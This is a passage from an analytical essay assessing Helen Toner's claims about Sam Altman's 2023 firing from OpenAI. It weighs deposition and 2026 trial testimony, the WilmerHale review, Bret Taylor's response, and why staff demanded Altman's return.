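In her deposition, Murati stood by these criticisms but called her concerns "completely management related", which counts against using her as a witness to habitual deceit. She also said that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, as Bloomberg Government reported, and gave the GPT-4 Turbo review as an example. Robertson and colleagues report that she also described him as telling people what they wanted to hear and putting off controversial decisions, and said the problems persisted after his return. Murati seems to have seen his unreliability as part of a wider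 failure to manage people clearly.

Murati was also the first person to sign the employee letter. Her signature does not contradict her complaints, because she distrusted the way the board had handled the firing and thought the company might fall apart. But it fits badly with Toner's claim that both executives thought Altman could not change and should not lead OpenAI to AGI. Either Murati had been less categorical in private than Toner remembers, or she decided that losing the company would be worse than keeping Altman. Toner was scathing in her testimony, saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

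McCauley went further than Murati. According to Field and Lopatto, she testified that employees had begun to copy Altman's behaviour, producing "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". As a director, McCauley could speak directly about what Altman told the board, but she was less well placed to describe life inside the company. Sutskever said he saw her at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, so much of what she knew about the staff must have come from people like him and Murati.

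### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner also told The TED AI Show that Altman's previous employer, Y Combinator, had fired him. Altman became its president in 2014 and left in 2019. The Washington Post had reported in November 2023 that Paul Graham, a Y Combinator founder, flew from Britain to San Francisco to dismiss him.

Two days after Toner's interview came out, Graham denied it. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, according to Graham, his wife and Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work at OpenAI full-time, Y Combinator would need someone else to run it, and Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote.

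Farrow and Marantz describe a less amicable departure. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), they report that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners were frustrated enough with Altman's behaviour to complain to Graham. Graham and Livingston spoke frankly with Altman, and Graham then began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Altman told some partners that he would become chairman instead. Y Combinator announced that move in May 2019, then edited the announcement to say he had no formal position there. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had not resisted leaving, and he has maintained in depositions that Y Combinator never fired him. Graham has publicly disputed their account.

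Toner's claim that Y Combinator fired Altman goes further than the evidence. Graham, who would have been one of the people firing him, says it did not happen. But Graham is friendly to Altman, and even if he describes the ultimatum accurately, partners may have wanted Altman gone for other reasons. The evidence better supports saying that Y Combinator's leaders made Altman choose and that some partners had complained about him. The Sutskever memo adds no reliable evidence, because its version passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever.

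Toner's claim about Loopt, the location-sharing start-up that Altman co-founded as a student, is even weaker evidence about 2023. She said that Loopt's managers had "apparently" asked its board twice to fire him for deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same in December 2023, citing unnamed sources, and added that the board kept him until the company was sold.

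### Altman's answer under oath

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to an unqualified yes, according to Quartz (2026). When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman answered only indirectly, saying he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

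Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Piedmont Exedra reports that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. This is surprising because their depositions had been public since January, though he may have meant only that he had not followed their exact words.

Molo also returned to Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. His answer to the Senate was accurate if "equity" meant shares he held himself, but a senator asking whether he made a lot of money would probably have wanted to know about the indirect interest too.

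Altman testified that he had never received money from the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone with equity would have faced adverse tax consequences. This is a plausible reason for putting the fund in his name, but it does not explain why he failed to tell the directors.

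Discussing the firing, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco. He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He thus denied intending to deceive the directors, but this leaves open whether he told them things that were untrue. His explanation could cover the GPT-4 approvals but is harder to apply to McCauley's supposed view of Toner. Altman is not known to have said under oath what he told Sutskever about that view.

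## Bret Taylor's response, the law firm's review and Altman's return

A couple of hours before finishing Toner's episode, the makers of The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript and invited him to comment. The reply came from Taylor, and Sidhu read it out at the end. Taylor said the board was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", and he made three points:

- An independent committee of the board had worked with WilmerHale on an extensive review of the events.
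- WilmerHale had concluded that the firing did not stem from worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast development was going, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
- Over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the former board's resignation.

Taylor did not mention ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, the safety reviews or McCauley's supposed wish for Toner to leave the board. His second and third points are accurate, but neither contradicts any of Toner's examples.

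### How independent the review was

Taylor and Summers joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and D'Angelo stayed on as the third director. The new board appointed Taylor and Summers as a special committee. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as Taylor announced in an update OpenAI (2023) published on 8 December.

It seems fair to call the review "extensive." By OpenAI's account, the lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the former board's advisers. They examined the complaints that had reached the directors and some other issues they found themselves. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that they had interviewed him.

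"Independent" is harder to judge. Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the former directors had suggested Summers, which counts in the committee's favour. But Altman himself had suggested Taylor, before the weekend of the firing. At the Musk trial, Molo produced texts from that weekend in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed appointments that would please all three. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Taylor was one of the people they discussed appointing.

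Sutskever is a useful witness here because he had wanted Altman removed. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, he said no, but he also said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Taylor testified on 11 May 2026, after Nadella and Sutskever. DW's report of his testimony the next day covered only a takeover offer from a consortium led by Musk's company xAI, which has no bearing on how he ran the review.

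The committee's position was awkward whatever its members' intentions. Taylor and Summers were two of the three directors who received their own recommendation, and deciding that Altman should go would have reopened a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. This is no reason to think WilmerHale's lawyers slanted their findings. But the "full confidence" in Altman that OpenAI announced in March 2024 came from the committee and the board, so it deserves less weight than the findings.

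Taylor said in March that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo endorsed Altman less than four months after voting to fire him.

Toner and McCauley had criticized the review in The Economist on 26 May 2024, two days before the TED interview came out. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes their complaint that OpenAI "relayed few specifics" to justify its conclusion and had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that commissioning an external review was "the first step we took". Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks they avoided scrutiny, but it does not explain why OpenAI published so little.

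There may have been no written report to publish. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said the lawyers submitted their report on the day the review closed. But Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, reported that the inquiry never produced a written one. The New Yorker's version is probably right, because OpenAI's own summary mentions several briefings to the committee but no written report. If so, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who joined the board the day OpenAI announced the results, had no full report to check the summary against.

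Companies often keep internal investigations private, and Toner and McCauley were in a weak position to complain about missing detail after giving a one-sentence explanation themselves in November. Still, outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale assessed the GPT-4 approvals or the conversation about McCauley.

### What WilmerHale found

Toner accused Altman of misleading the board. Taylor's list of things that did not cause the firing includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the directors. The fuller summary from March is much closer to Toner's account, but a listener could easily have concluded from Taylor's response that the lawyers had rejected it.

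| WilmerHale's finding, as OpenAI summarised it | Did Taylor repeat it in May 2024? |
|---|---|
| The firing did not arise from concerns about safety, pace, finances or statements to outsiders | Yes |
| A breakdown in trust between the former board and Altman led to it | No |
| The November announcement accurately gave the board's decision and reasons | No |
| The directors thought firing Altman would ease management problems and did not expect to destabilise the company | No |
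| They acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond | No |
| They had the discretion to fire him | No |
| His conduct "did not mandate removal" | No |

Taylor left out findings that would have helped Altman as well as findings that would have helped Toner, so he may just have wanted a short statement. He had been kinder to the directors in March, when he told reporters that the review had found they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop. Neither OpenAI's written summary nor his reply to Toner includes that phrase.

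The finding about the announcement matters because people had long suspected a hidden reason for the firing. Reuters had reported that employees sent the board a letter about a breakthrough known as Q*. In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution (*Helen Toner*), Toner called this "totally false". She said the directors knew about the research but never received such a letter. She and WilmerHale therefore agree that the directors' published reason was their real one.

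OpenAI's summary of the review gives no cause for the loss of trust and no opinion on whether Altman deserved it, so it does not show that the board had a good reason to fire him. Lawyers can confirm that four directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid with them without deciding whether he had been. Some readers nevertheless take "loss of trust" as a polite way of saying that Altman lied.

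The statement that his conduct "did not mandate removal" has caused more confusion. The opening sentence of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) accurately refers to wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", but the headline suggests an acquittal. A board must fire a chief executive for some things, such as stealing from the company, but for many others it may choose whether to fire him. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that nothing had forced them to act, which puts Altman's conduct in the second group. That group could include anything from a few careless omissions to a good deal of dishonesty.

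Whether the directors used their discretion well is a separate question, which law firms usually leave to the client. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the jury in the Musk trial one standard for answering it. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Molo's version of the facts was true. His standard is sensible enough, but applying it requires knowing what Altman told the directors, which OpenAI's summary does not include.

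Along with the findings, the new board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees. These changes are equally sensible whether the old directors had been getting too little information, as Toner maintained, or the old board had been badly organised.

### Why the staff wanted Altman back

When Taylor cited the staff's wishes against Toner, his figure of 95% came from an employee letter that had suggested him for the board. Staff signed it on Monday 20 November. They threatened to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, reinstated both men and appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone.

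The letter's signatories complained that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, had negotiated in bad faith, and had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations despite many requests. They wrote little about Altman himself, and did not call him honest or praise his leadership. The letter is strong evidence of what employees thought of how the directors handled the firing, but much weaker evidence on whether Altman had been candid with the board, since most of the staff had no way of knowing what he told it.

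Toner gave The TED AI Show several reasons for the signatures. The first is that people inside the company heard that the only alternative to Altman's immediate return, with a board of his choosing and no accountability, was the destruction of OpenAI. Sutskever's testimony partly supports this. He described a meeting at which the executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission.

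According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner answered that OpenAI's collapse would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more directly than that. The signatories quoted a version of the remark in their letter. Toner was right in principle, because a charity that exists to make AGI safe might have to close a company that was making it dangerous. Sutskever granted that he could imagine such extreme circumstances, but his own answer at the time was "definitely" no. Still, the remark was a disastrous thing to tell frightened executives, because it gave employees a reason to believe that the directors would let OpenAI collapse.

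Toner is right that the final deal matched neither option. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman did not regain his until March, and an outside review followed. But calling the choice false relies a little too much on hindsight. Employees could not have known on the Monday that such a compromise was available, and their own threat to leave made collapse likely.

Toner also pointed to money, since some employees were about to earn a lot from a tender offer, a sale in which investors buy shares from staff, and a mass departure would have put it at risk. She mentioned more sympathetic motives too, such as loyalty to colleagues and belief in the work. She said people were also scared of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, so those with bad experiences kept quiet once a campaign for his return began.

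The sworn evidence supports fear of collapse as a reason for signing better than it supports either of these. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*, report that Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had testified earlier that he was not worried about losing his equity, although he had more at stake than almost anyone. Murati had also feared that the company might fall apart. Both had something to lose by giving a less flattering reason, and the testimony of two senior executives doesn't show why some 700 employees signed. But Toner offers no direct evidence about how many people signed for the money.

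The evidence of retaliation is also limited. Sutskever's memo had an entry on it, but the entry came from Murati. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote publicly that Altman had lied to him on various occasions and had treated others worse. This is consistent with people speaking more freely after they leave, but Irving described deceit and manipulation, not reprisals. A fair number of employees may have been afraid, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

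Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the court that she worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. A count of signatures does not measure concern about the settlement. It also does not measure complaints about Altman's honesty, since the 95% Taylor cited includes both executives who had given the directors evidence against him.

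### The negotiations over Altman's return

Altman told Fridman that OpenAI's executives first told him on Friday evening that they planned to fight his firing. The two directors who called him on Saturday morning said they had not meant to destabilise things and did not want to destroy a lot of value. At first he did not want to come back. After thinking about the staff, partners and shareholders, he set out what he would need, including new directors, because he did not think he could work with the old board as it was. He then kept hearing that a deal was close, until the board appointed Shear.

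The directors have said much less about the weekend. Toner did not mention the Saturday call in the TED interview, and Altman did not name the callers, so the invitation may have come from the whole board or from two worried members. His account of what they said matches WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not foreseen the upheaval. Sutskever said under oath that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

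Sutskever also described a proposal, which Altman left out of his account, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told the other directors about it on the Saturday or the Sunday, but he did not know which company had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner probably the most.

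If both men remember correctly, some directors were asking Altman to return at about the time the board was considering handing the company to a competitor. The directors either disagreed among themselves or had no settled plan for after the firing. Either would help explain why Altman found the negotiations so confusing.

Altman's side was campaigning too. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her account was secondhand, but it would have been normal for Altman to fight for his job. He did not have full control of events either. While he was out of office, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

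Microsoft's role is disputed. Wang reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and stability at OpenAI while preparing to hire the staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement and in choosing the new board. Nadella's texts with Altman and Taylor support the claim about the board. He had little need to demand the reinstatement once he had offered jobs to Altman and the entire staff.

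### How carefully the directors acted

Toner describes several weeks of intensive discussion, while WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry. Both accounts can be true, because the four directors could have talked for weeks without investigating much. Sutskever did not recall the directors discussing whether to question the people named in his memo. As far as he knew, no director had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness.

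Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, said that "the process was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Altman had told Fridman something similar. Sutskever's financial ties to OpenAI are a reason to discount his view somewhat, but he had little to gain by criticising a process in which he had played such a large part, and WilmerHale had reached much the same conclusion.

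The directors kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them, and the following days suggest they were right to worry. Secrecy ruled out a long inquiry with dozens of interviews, but the directors could still have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers investigated, which would presumably have needed the same four votes. Leave might have failed too, since he could still have rallied the staff from home. But it would at least have given him a chance to answer and spared the directors from defending a final decision on evidence they had barely checked. Lopatto (2026) reported Altman's testimony that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop.

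The need to keep the firing secret from Altman doesn't excuse the directors' silence after the announcement, when he already knew. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she still has confidentiality obligations as a former director, and that going into detail would drag in people who do not need to be involved. The second reason may have mattered a great deal in November 2023, because most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who was by then the interim chief executive. But the board could presumably have released some of its own information, such as the examples of the GPT-4 approvals and the Startup Fund, without exposing her. The directors gave the staff neither example, even when Shear, whom they had chosen to run the company, was also asking for evidence.
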